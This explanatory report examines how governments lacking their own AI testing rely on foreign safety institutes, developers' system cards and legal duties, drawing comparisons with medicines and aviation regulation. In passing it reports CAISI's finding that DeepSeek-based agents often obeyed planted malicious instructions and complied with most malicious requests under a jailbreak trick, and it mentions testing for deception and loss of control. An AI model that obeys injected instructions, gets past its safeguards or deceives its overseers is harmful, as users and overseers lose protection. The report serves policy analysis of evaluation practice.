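# How countries without their own AI testing rely on foreign safety institutes and developers' self-assessments

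## Who tests frontier AI models, and who relies on the results

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Current examples, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos, can write software, answer research questions and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them, while people and firms in almost every country use them. Many of the abilities that make these models useful also make them risky. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws can help an engineer repair a power company's network or help a criminal break into it. Governments therefore want to know what a new model can do, if possible before its developer releases it.

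Testers study models mainly through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. To learn what a model can do, they give it tasks of known difficulty, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and count how many it completes. To learn what it tends to do, they let it work and watch whether it oversteps its instructions. To learn what someone could make it do, they act as hostile users and try to get past its safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. Human uplift tests compare how well people manage a dangerous task with and without the model's help.

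Finding a dangerous capability in such a test is stronger evidence than finding none. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that evaluations can show that a capability is present but cannot prove that it is absent. A model that fails a hacking task may be unable to do it, or the testers may have given it poor tools, too little time or clumsy instructions. Testers' efforts to draw out a model's full ability are called elicitation, and a reader who sees only the final score cannot tell how much of it they did.

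### Developers, safety institutes and auditors

The developer almost always tests a model first. In a developer self-assessment, the company runs its own tests, judges the risk itself, and usually publishes the results and its judgement in a document called a system card. The company knows the model better than any outsider because its staff can examine it during training, look at its internal workings and switch off its safeguards. But it also decides whether to release the model and earns money from the release. Most leading developers do some safety testing, under pressure from competition, reputation and law, though *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes participation as "neither universal nor consistent".

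A safety institute is a body that a government sets up to evaluate advanced AI, whatever its official name. The British one began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its American counterpart is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The OECD's *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay written soon after the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, lists three functions for such bodies: evaluating models, doing or sponsoring AI safety research, and sharing information among governments, companies and researchers.

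Government testers can use secret information that companies may lack. Some tests, particularly those that touch on national security, need information that only authorised officials may handle, and a company checking whether its model helps with weapons may not know which answers should worry it. AISI is the usual example of an institute that does this well. In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Marta Granados Hernández writes that AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. She reports that when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it found more than twelve weaknesses that could have helped someone make a biological weapon, and that they were fixed before release. But AISI tests models by agreement with the companies and cannot order a developer to do anything.

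An independent auditor checks a developer's claims and belongs to neither the developer nor the government. Two well-known organisations of this general kind are METR, a research institute in Berkeley that tests whether models can act and replicate on their own, and Apollo Research in London, which looks for deceptive behaviour. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for independence. Evaluators must be able to judge and publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers, they must be able to run and repeat the tests, and their institution must last long enough to keep doing so. An auditor with a few weeks of borrowed access may meet the first condition and fail the other two.

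For some models, other countries have only the developer's own claims to rely on. As of January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* had found no case of a third party testing a Chinese system before release. The obstacles it cites are legal barriers to foreign auditors, differences in language and culture, and companies' reluctance to give access to assessors from a rival country.

### How a finding reaches a country that ran no tests

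Most governments read other bodies' test results instead of testing models themselves. Suppose that a health ministry in a country without a testing programme must decide whether its hospitals may use a new model. The developer has tested the model and published a system card, and an institute abroad may have published a summary of its own tests. The ministry's officials read these documents before deciding. Reliance means giving weight to another body's assessment while remaining responsible for one's own decision. If the model later gives patients dangerous advice, the ministry will have to answer for it, even though others did the testing.

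Information is lost each time a finding is passed on. A developer's system card leaves out the full transcripts, the tests that the company tried and dropped, and most of the detail about elicitation. The company also chose which risks to test for. The OECD essay noted in 2024 that developers had no standard approach to the quality and consistency of their evaluations. Without one, it is hard to compare two companies' system cards and tell which model is safer.

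The institute abroad can partly make up for this, because its staff have used the model themselves. But it tests only the models that companies submit, so for many models the ministry will find no second document. Even when the institute tests a model, it cannot publish everything it learns, because information about a model's capabilities is often commercially sensitive and can bear on national security. A public summary can give the number of weaknesses testers found in the safeguards against biological weapons, but it can hardly explain how to exploit them. The developer learns those details and the institute's own government can learn them, but the ministry abroad gets only the summary.

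Ministry officials who rely on foreign test results cannot rerun the test, vary it, or ask the model questions that the foreign testers didn't think of. They also tend to learn of risks late. Adan and colleagues examined twelve projects from 2022 to 2025 that evaluated AI for African languages, institutions or users. None documented access to a model before its release, so their findings came after developers had decided to release the models.

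The system card and the institute's summary are also less independent than they look, because the developer granted the institute its access and agreed to how long it would last. Agreement between the two documents is still evidence, but weaker than agreement between two unconnected testers.

Foreign testing can still inform other governments quickly. When Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, AISI was, according to CEPA, the only body outside the United States with access to assess its safety. Within a week, AISI published an evaluation that warned about the model's ability to hack into critical infrastructure. This gave every other government outside the United States a public finding from a tester other than Anthropic.

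### Dependence on access, on skill and on law

Countries that cannot test frontier models may lack at least three things, which are often lumped together as "capacity". A country can have one of these without the others. It may depend on others for access to the model, because the developer or the developer's government decides who can use it and when. It may depend on others for trained staff, computing power, test sets and the software to run them. It may also lack legal authority over the developer, so that it can neither demand a test nor act on a bad result.

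The United Kingdom's AISI has the expertise to test frontier models and has hired from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories. It publishes its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. It has no statutory power over developers, and its access to their models depends on goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. By October the White House had reportedly reversed the decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

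The European Union is close to the opposite case, with stronger legal powers than technical skill. Its AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has legal powers to obtain information about models and to fine their developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the Office as under-resourced for its mandate. The Office has contracted METR to support its methods for assessing whether a model could escape human control.

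Kenya's position is harder to label. In 2025 its institute joined a test of AI agents, models that act on a computer by themselves, under the international network of safety institutes. Kenyan staff built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the tests ran on a lead country's platform. Adan and colleagues describe this as a split between design authority, the power to decide what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, control of the computing, data, funding and model access that a test runs on. Kenya gained some design authority but, on the public record, no infrastructure authority. In the twelve African projects, evaluators who controlled only the design never got beyond partial independence. Adan and colleagues concede that this link is partly built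 into their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

A comparison with Canada suggests that Kenya's position depends on how institutes divide the work as well as on what each can afford. Across the Network's three published joint exercises, Canada also has no documented role in running a model. Its part was close to Kenya's, consisting of translation, annotation and written analysis for Cantonese and Farsi. The documents don't show whether either country chose its role, and either may have had an unrecorded role in running a model.

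A country needs computers, trained staff and access to a model to test it, so the remedy depends on which of these it lacks. Supplying one does little if another is missing. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them, solve only the access problem. Free software such as Inspect lowers the cost of equipment, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cautions that tools protect only partly where no institution has authority to act on the findings.

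### What twenty jurisdictions have put in writing

The study by Schwab and colleagues, published in August 2026, is the most detailed count of how governments outside the two leading countries have dealt with this. It covers twenty AI middle powers, which are jurisdictions that are significant in the use or regulation of AI but host no frontier developer. They are the European Union and nineteen others, from France, the United Kingdom and Japan to Peru, Nigeria and Kenya. France and Canada are borderline, since Mistral and Cohere build general-purpose models there. The study includes both because, on published estimates, neither company has used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model, the threshold California law sets for frontier models.

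Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, regulatory guidance, national strategies and pending bills using the same search terms. They recorded every provision on general-purpose AI that covered assessment of large-scale risks, evaluation and verification, prohibitions and their monitoring, or the reporting of serious incidents. When they completed a search and found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. A language model proposed many of the entries, and a researcher checked each against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the results for every jurisdiction. The team left out defence and national security, where governments often do not publish their rules, so the counts cover only civilian policy.

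The search found 382 provisions in 101 documents, and only 85 of them (22 percent) are in binding law. Of the 382, 136 concern evaluation and verification, spread over sixteen jurisdictions. Only six of those 136 are binding, and the rest are in guidance, strategies or draft laws. Two of the six, one in the EU AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act of 2025, require the company that built the model to evaluate it.

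Ninety of the 136 evaluation provisions can be met by self-assessment, and thirty by an independent third party's assessment. The two groups overlap because some documents offer a choice. Slightly more of the evaluation provisions apply to deployers, the organisations that use a model, than to the providers that supply it (43 against 40), so many of the self-assessments are done by an agency or firm checking a tool it has adopted, not by a frontier developer checking its own model. The documents name sixteen different mechanisms, from safety testing to certification, but the great majority of the provisions set no threshold for passing.

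Schwab and colleagues sort the jurisdictions into four groups by who is responsible for evaluation. The European Union makes providers responsible by law. In the United Kingdom, the state does the evaluations, and companies take part by agreement. Singapore publishes methods, including a testing toolkit called AI Verify, but doesn't require anyone to use them. The United Arab Emirates relies on existing supervisors. Its central bank expects the financial institutions it licenses to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would put them in the same group as the European Union, but none has passed.

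Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have some official body for evaluating AI, but only the European AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. The others, including AISI, can publish results or advise ministers, but developers are free to ignore the findings. The GPT-5 case shows that a developer may well listen anyway, at least when an institute brings it a specific flaw before release. The lack of enforcement power would matter most with a developer that disagreed about the risk or stood to lose a lot from a delay.

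The figures come from a draft working paper that is open for comments. It is inconsistent on Taiwan, which a summary table lists as having provisions on evaluation and the text describes as having none. The researchers chose the sample for its range, so the percentages do not carry over to other countries. Their framework draws partly on the EU AI Act, which makes the European Union's strong result a little less surprising. The coding also covers only formal powers. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there read ministry guidance as "obey", so a country without binding law may have more control over companies than the count suggests. The AI Office may have less control than its powers imply if it lacks the staff to use them. Corrections of this size seem unlikely to change the main result, that governments have built bodies to test models but mostly given them no power to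 act.

A government that cannot test frontier models itself has roughly five options, each with its defenders. It can rely on safety institutes abroad, rely on developers' own tests and back them with legal duties, rely on independent auditors, build the means to test at home, or give up on judging the models and regulate how people use them. The defenders disagree largely over whether access to new models lasts, whether someone who did not run a test can check its result, and whether a result from abroad holds at home.

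## The case for relying on foreign safety institutes

The argument for relying on foreign institutes starts with the difficulty of testing frontier models well. An institute needs specialists who can draw out a model's full ability, and developers hire many of them. It needs secure rooms and computers, because some tests concern biological weapons or attacks on power grids. It also needs a developer willing to hand over an unreleased model for long enough to test it. Any rich government can buy the secure rooms, but if thirty governments compete for the same few specialists and the same few weeks before a release, most will end up with an institute that cannot test these models well. Supporters would have a few institutes test frontier models and the others specialise in what they know best, with all of them sharing methods and results.

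The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made this case in late 2024, just before ten governments first met to coordinate their institutes. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), institutes' budgets were around $10 million a year, and the more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff. Britain's had about $65 million a year. If the smaller institutes each built their own version of the same hacking test, they would spend much of their budgets repeating one another's work.

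Developers also have reasons to prefer a few testers. Every extra institute with early access takes up engineers' time and adds another place an unreleased model could leak from. CSIS warned that if ten jurisdictions each required companies to prove safety by a different measure, the cost could become prohibitive.

Smaller countries would still contribute. CSIS suggested that the American, British and Singaporean institutes do more of the work at first, that members such as Kenya and Australia take on narrower tasks, and that the roles shift as institutes mature. Kenyan staff who know how fraudsters write in Kiswahili, for example, can build a better test for that kind of fraud than most people in London could.

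An institute also earns nothing from a model's release, which makes its findings easier to trust than a developer's. It can easily share those findings, as AISI did when it publicly warned about Claude Mythos.

### What the Network does and does not share

The Network is meant to organise this division of labour. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched it at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The founding statement listed things members might do together, such as coordinating research, sharing information and building evaluations, but set no specific goals.

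In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and changed the group's name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator. In its announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, Britain's science ministry, DSIT, attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new remit is formally narrower. Members work on how to measure a model, and each government decides which risks matter and what to do about them.

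In February 2026 the Network published what its members had agreed so far. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points:

- Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they build it.
- They should describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test.
- They should choose whether to measure a model at its best or in ordinary use.
- They should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts.
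- They should report each evaluation separately and say how much elicitation went into it.
- They should make the headline findings clear to people who are not specialists.
- They should give uncertainty estimates and make tests resemble real use.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

Each of these would help a ministry that reads foreign reports. But the list doesn't define what result would make a model too dangerous to release, or require any member to test a model or share its findings with the others.

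Members left open whether to build every test around a theory of how harm would occur, what to do first with limited money and staff, how much to publish, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system, meaning a model together with its tools and safeguards. They have since divided up some of these questions, much as supporters of pooling would want. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems, France's about priorities and Canada's about disclosure. The Network also finished its first best-practice document that July.

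Canada's safety institute argues for as much openness as possible, combined with "selective disclosure", which means holding back sensitive details such as test questions on weapons and hacking or successful ways around a model's safeguards. Publishing these details could help an attacker, and it could also spoil the test, since developers might train later models on the questions. Both are good reasons, but they apply most strongly to the gravest risks, so a government that relies on foreign testing gets the least detail where a mistake would do the most harm.

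Members share methods and tools such as Inspect, and they work on joint tests. The Network's announcements of December 2025, February 2026 and July 2026 describe no arrangement for members to receive one another's unpublished results from pre-deployment tests. Before the Network's first meeting, CSIS warned that the law might limit the sharing of sensitive information about models. In the closest known case, two members, the American and British institutes, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release in late 2024, with the companies' agreement. As far as the public record shows, Kenya's membership gives it a say in methods but no more access to information about unreleased models than Peru has as a non-member.

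### How medicines regulators rely on one another

Medicines regulators have dealt with a similar shortage for decades, because few countries can afford to review every new drug from scratch. The World Health Organization (WHO) published good reliance practices for them in 2021. As in AI testing, a regulator that relies on another's work is still responsible for its own decision. Recognition, by contrast, means accepting another regulator's decision without further assessment, and it usually needs a binding legal basis.

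Suppose the European regulator has approved a heart drug and a company applies to sell it in a country with a small agency. Under recognition, the agency treats the European approval as sufficient. Under reliance, it must check that the drug matches the approved one in ingredients, strength, manufacturing process and intended use. It should then ask whether the European conclusion applies in its own country, where patients may have other illnesses, take other medicines or store the tablets in a hotter climate. It may also review some of the underlying data itself, or share the review with other agencies.

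A drug regulator that relies on foreign assessments must still monitor side effects after a drug goes on sale, inspect products on the local market and control local labelling itself, and it needs competent scientists for all of this. WHO also asks it to publish a list of the regulators it trusts and its criteria for choosing them. Where possible, it should work from the original assessment, not from the decision of a regulator that itself relied on someone else's. WHO argues that reliance frees scarce staff for work that only a local agency can do, which is probably the best argument for reliance in AI as well.

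Medicines regulators commonly rely on foreign approvals. *Regulatory reliance to approve new medicinal products*, a study of Latin America and the Caribbean, found that 13 of 20 regulators recognise an approval from elsewhere or use it to shorten their own review. According to the study, reliance can lead to indiscriminate approval of products whose benefit is unknown unless the trusted regulator based its decision on the best evidence, and the local regulator adapts that decision to its own country and has a strong team that can respond when new evidence contradicts the original decision. Full recognition is much rarer. Among medium and large regulators, only Mexico and, more recently, the United Kingdom and New Zealand use it, according to *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment*.

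AI testing meets few of these conditions so far. Some apply to the foreign institute and others to the government relying on it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an assessment of 24 countries based on public documents, provides a recent count for the conditions on governments.

| Condition in medicines | AI testing in late 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The relying authority stays responsible for its decision | Any government can arrange this for itself | Yes |
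| Assessors follow common standards | The Network has agreed broad practices, but by February 2026 had no agreed report template | Partly |
| The relying authority can get the full assessment, in confidence if necessary | Institutes publish summaries, and the Network has announced no way to share the rest | Rarely |
| An outside body has checked the competence of the trusted authority | Safety institutes have no counterpart to WHO's grading of medicines regulators | No |
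| The product at home is the one that the trusted authority assessed | A developer can change a hosted model after the test, and users cannot easily tell | Mainly for open-weight models |
| The relying authority watches for harm after approval | About a quarter of the countries that the World Internet Conference assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents | In some countries |

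After Singapore's medicines regulator reached level 4, the top of WHO's scale for regulators, WHO listed it as an authority that others can rely on. According to *From benchmarking to global leadership*, regulators in Australia, Switzerland and South Africa, among others, now treat it as a reference. A ministry choosing between AISI's findings and those of a newer institute has no such grading to guide it. It has to judge the institutes by their reputations, which in AISI's case is good, and by what they have published about their methods.

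The condition that the product in use be the same as the one assessed is harder to meet in AI than in medicine. A drug company can promise to make the tablets that the regulator assessed. But an institute may test an early version of a model with its safeguards switched off, while a hospital buys a later version with its own instructions, connected to patient records. The institute's result is still useful evidence of what the underlying model can do, though it is much weaker evidence of how the hospital's product will behave.

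A government could borrow two rules from medicines regulation without waiting for a treaty. WHO expects a manufacturer to confirm that its product is the same as the one first assessed and to point out anything it has learned since the first application. A health ministry could put the same duty in its contract with an AI developer, requiring it to name the version that the institute tested and report any changes. WHO also expects a manufacturer that holds a confidential assessment to give it to the relying regulator when the public version isn't enough. An AI developer often knows what an institute found, so the ministry could ask for those findings as a condition of purchase. It would lose very little by asking, though a small buyer has little leverage, and the developer might refuse or the institute's secrecy rules might forbid disclosure.

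### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities rely on one another more heavily than AI testers do, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows how that can fail. The authority in the country where an aircraft is designed certifies it, and authorities elsewhere review that work without repeating all of it, a step called validation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies Boeing's aircraft, and it had delegated much of the detailed work on the MAX to Boeing's own staff. The aircraft had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a pilot's command. One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

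The FAA then chartered the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign authorities, including those of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China and Europe. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) covers the foreign validation of the aircraft as well as the American certification. The panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about how MCAS worked to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). It also concluded that Boeing staff doing delegated work had come under "undue pressures". Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about the system, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).

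A foreign authority that accepted the FAA's certificate was therefore relying in part on Boeing, and probably had little idea how much. WHO warns about this kind of chain when it tells regulators to work from the original assessment. Similarly, a ministry that reads an AI safety institute's summary also relies on the information and the version of the model that the developer chose to give the institute.

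AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes the panel's finding that, with adequate engagement and oversight by the FAA, the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety. Defenders of reliance can fairly say that the MAX is an argument for better oversight by the regulator that other countries rely on. They can add that AISI's staff test the model themselves, so AISI depends less on the company's paperwork than the FAA did.

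The other authorities' next steps are harder to carry over to AI. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash and the European Union a day later, both before the FAA did. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency would not rely on the FAA's eventual clearance alone, so it reviewed the redesign and flew its own tests in 2020. It let the aircraft return in January 2021, about two months after the FAA did, with some added conditions. Its director said it would look more closely at American projects in future. Canada also did its own review and set extra requirements for pilots.

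These authorities could stop relying on the FAA because they had kept their own engineers and test pilots and had the legal power to ground an aircraft. Few governments that now read foreign AI test results have anything similar. If they lost confidence in an institute, many could do little more than advise people against using the models it had tested. This may be the strongest reason for a relying country to keep a small technical team of its own, even if that team never tests a frontier model.

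### Whose interests an institute serves

An institute can do honest work and still choose its questions to suit its own government. The American institute, CAISI, is open about this. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), a statement from NIST, which houses CAISI, says that CAISI participates in the Network to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will continue "to advocate for U.S. interests" there. The aim is older than the present administration. A 2024 CSIS paper, funded by Microsoft, argued that the Network would help the United States shape safety practices that apply mainly to American companies, and named the EU's rules as a place to use that influence.

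CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, is the best-known example of the problem. DeepSeek is a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. It downloaded the DeepSeek models and ran them on its own computers, so the evaluation did not test DeepSeek's online service or any filters on it.

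The American models did better on most measures, with the widest gaps in security. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, that model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party about four times as often as the American models did. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

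CAISI's choice of questions is easier to criticise than its measurements. It tested whether models repeated the Chinese government's claims but not whether they repeated the American government's, and a ministry in Brasília might want to know both. It compared only American and Chinese models. Anyone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so its refusal rate is a poor measure of what a determined attacker could do with it. Lutnick's conclusion is the hardest to apply elsewhere, because American AI is also foreign in most of the world.

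The usual reply to doubts about CAISI's results is that DeepSeek's weights are public, so anyone can rerun the tests. A foreign university with enough computing power can download the model and repeat the public tests, which gives an institute a reason not to publish a false number. CAISI's private tests are harder to check. Outsiders can check CAISI's results for Chinese open-weight models, where the US government would welcome a harsh verdict, but not for closed American models, where it might welcome a mild one, unless the developer gives them similar access.

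None of this shows that CAISI has ever altered a result. It does suggest that a relying government should give more weight to findings that go against the interests of the institute's own government, such as an American finding of a serious flaw in an American model. It should also consult more than one institute. AISI is an obvious second source because it answers to a different government, but its early access depends on Washington. Washington recently blocked that access and lifted the block on 11 October 2026, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

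A similar worry arises in medicine. *Trust Beyond Borders*, a study of European influence on access to medicines abroad, examines how much independent judgement poorer regulators can keep when lack of money and the design of approval procedures steer them towards a few agencies in richer countries. WHO answers that each regulator decides for itself whom to rely on. That is true in law, but it helps less when there are only one or two agencies to choose from, as with a model that only AISI and CAISI have tested before release.

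### Proposals for mutual recognition

Mutual recognition would go further than reliance, since each country would accept the other's results without repeating the tests. For medicines, WHO notes that such agreements take considerable time and resources, because the two sides must first assess each other's systems and show that they are equivalent. It recommends building trust in stages, with regulators first exchanging assessment reports and later sharing the work or assessing products jointly. They may begin with lower-risk products.

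The proposals for AI are still cautious. The World Internet Conference report, dated November 2026, suggests that institutes start by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". It recommends this order because testers who use different risk categories, test tasks and attack methods can reach different conclusions about the same model, so there is little point in recognising a foreign result until the results can be compared. The report also asks evaluators to state the limits of each test and to separate what a model could do by itself from the risk that remains with its safeguards on. Readers abroad need that distinction to tell whether an alarming result applies to the product on sale.

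The report does not settle how similar two institutes' methods must be before their results deserve recognition, or who would decide. It also finds few existing arrangements that recognition could build on. Fewer than 30 percent of its 24 countries have fairly stable arrangements in a category that combines mutual recognition of certificates, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement, while more than half take part in international standards work and the sharing of test methods. The figures come from public documents up to the end of August 2026, and the team warns against applying them to other countries.

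Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work on the proposal, with contributors from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and European research groups. China is not a member of the Network, so recognition among its ten members would leave out the country that builds most of the frontier models outside the United States. An agreement that included China would be far more useful to a third country, but it looks much harder to reach while CAISI describes its purpose as countering authoritarian influence.

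The Network has not followed WHO's sequence. Its members began joint tests early, without announcing any exchange of full reports on the most important models. Institutes learn each other's methods through joint tests, but a government deciding about a particular model needs the report on that model.

Mutual recognition would also do little for a country that tests nothing, because it has no results for others to recognise. The countries that test would save effort and developers would face fewer repeated tests, but the remaining countries would still rely on summaries. India is outside the Network, and *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, an opinion article in Hindustan Times, warns that the leading institutes will endorse standards that India can neither test nor shape.

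Such a country would get more from a one-way agreement, under which an institute gives the country its full report in confidence and tells it when the model changes. WHO's guidance already provides for such confidentiality agreements between medicines regulators. An AI institute would probably need the developer's consent, and perhaps its own government's, to sign one.

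## The case for relying on developers' own tests, backed by law

A government could also rely directly on the company that built the model. The developer has fuller access to the model than any outsider, has it months earlier, and already does much of the testing. A small government can't match that, but it can pass a law that requires developers to test their models, disclose the results and report serious incidents, and that punishes false or missing reports. It would then need lawyers and a few people who can read a technical report critically, and many more countries can afford them than can afford a testing laboratory.

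Some risks also arise before an institute gets involved, because a company may use a new model on its own systems long before release. An institute that has access to the model for a few weeks sees little of that period, but a legal duty on the developer can cover all of it. The European Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duties in the EU AI Act run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

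Careful defenders of this option want outside checks on what developers report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, calls its approach "trust but verify". Policymakers would set clear standards for what developers must publish, so that the rules draw on the industry's expertise. They would also protect whistleblowers and provide for third-party evaluations and a system for reporting harm after release. The report recommends this approach partly because developers had not settled on any common norms of transparency by mid-2025.

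### What a system card shows an outsider

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, is a recent example of a self-assessment. Its summary begins with the evaluations that the company's own safety policy requires. Anthropic's main judgement there is that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, a model it had already released for general use and rated as posing very low alignment risk. Alignment risk is the risk that a model itself acts against people's intentions. Anthropic also found no new worrying tendencies of this kind in Opus 5.

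The reasoning is that if the stronger model was safe enough to release, the weaker one probably is too. This saves a lot of work, and a company that has both models can check the comparison at any time. An outsider has to trust that Anthropic rated Fable 5 correctly and that a ranking of overall ability also holds for each dangerous skill. A model that is weaker overall can still be better at a particular skill, such as finding software flaws.

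Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons show how much depends on wording. The higher of the two, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy described it in terms of help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks changes in companies' documents, the test in version 3.3 is instead whether the model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and its staff may always have read the threshold that way, but the new wording seems harder to meet. A model that gave a competent team of chemists a great deal of help, but still left them needing one leading expert, would arguably meet the old threshold but not the new one.

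Nobody should test directly whether a model could replace a leading weapons scientist, because that would mean building the weapon. The developer's staff have to infer the answer from partial evidence, such as exam questions and uplift tests. A ministry abroad can read their conclusion and some of the scores, but it can't see how the staff weighed a mixed result or what score would have changed their minds.

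Cards also vary in how much they disclose. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi compared Anthropic's roughly 150-page card for that earlier model with Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro. Google repeatedly mentioned tests without giving the results, and Anthropic did the same several times despite its card's length.

A card can still answer practical questions that would otherwise leave a ministry guessing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, explains that they are one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Findings about what the underlying model can do therefore apply to both versions, but findings about safeguards may apply to only one, so a hospital should know which version its supplier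 uses. The card also commits the company to dated claims that a regulator can later compare with what happened.

### What developers have promised to do

The thresholds in a system card come from the developer's safety framework, a longer document describing how the company will find, measure and limit catastrophic risks. Twelve companies published one after the Seoul summit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, where they work, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They gave a score, supporting quotations and their reasons for each company on each criterion, so a reader who disagrees can see where.

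In their ideal framework, a company first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm, and then turns that into measurable thresholds. For example, it might decide that if a model solves a given share of hacking tasks, the safeguards must stop a given share of attacks. If the safeguards fall short, the company commits to pausing development or release until they improve.

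No company came close to this standard. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54 percent.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best existing commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
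| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Most companies scored near zero on looking for unidentified risks. All scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would tolerate, because they relied on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. On loss of control, most described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would use. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Some had weakened commitments between versions without explaining why.

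These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues recorded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involved judgement. Low scores are unsurprising when the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. Companies have also had time to revise their frameworks, as Anthropic has.

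The vague language is a bigger problem for a government that wants to rely on these documents. Many frameworks say that a company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate". An outsider can't tell whether a company has kept such a promise, and a court would have trouble too. Several companies also judge their risk against competitors', so they could all lower their standards together without breaking their word. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks currently work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

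### How the EU rules work

The EU AI Act sets some of the content of these promises by law. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate their models and document the tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The risks include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

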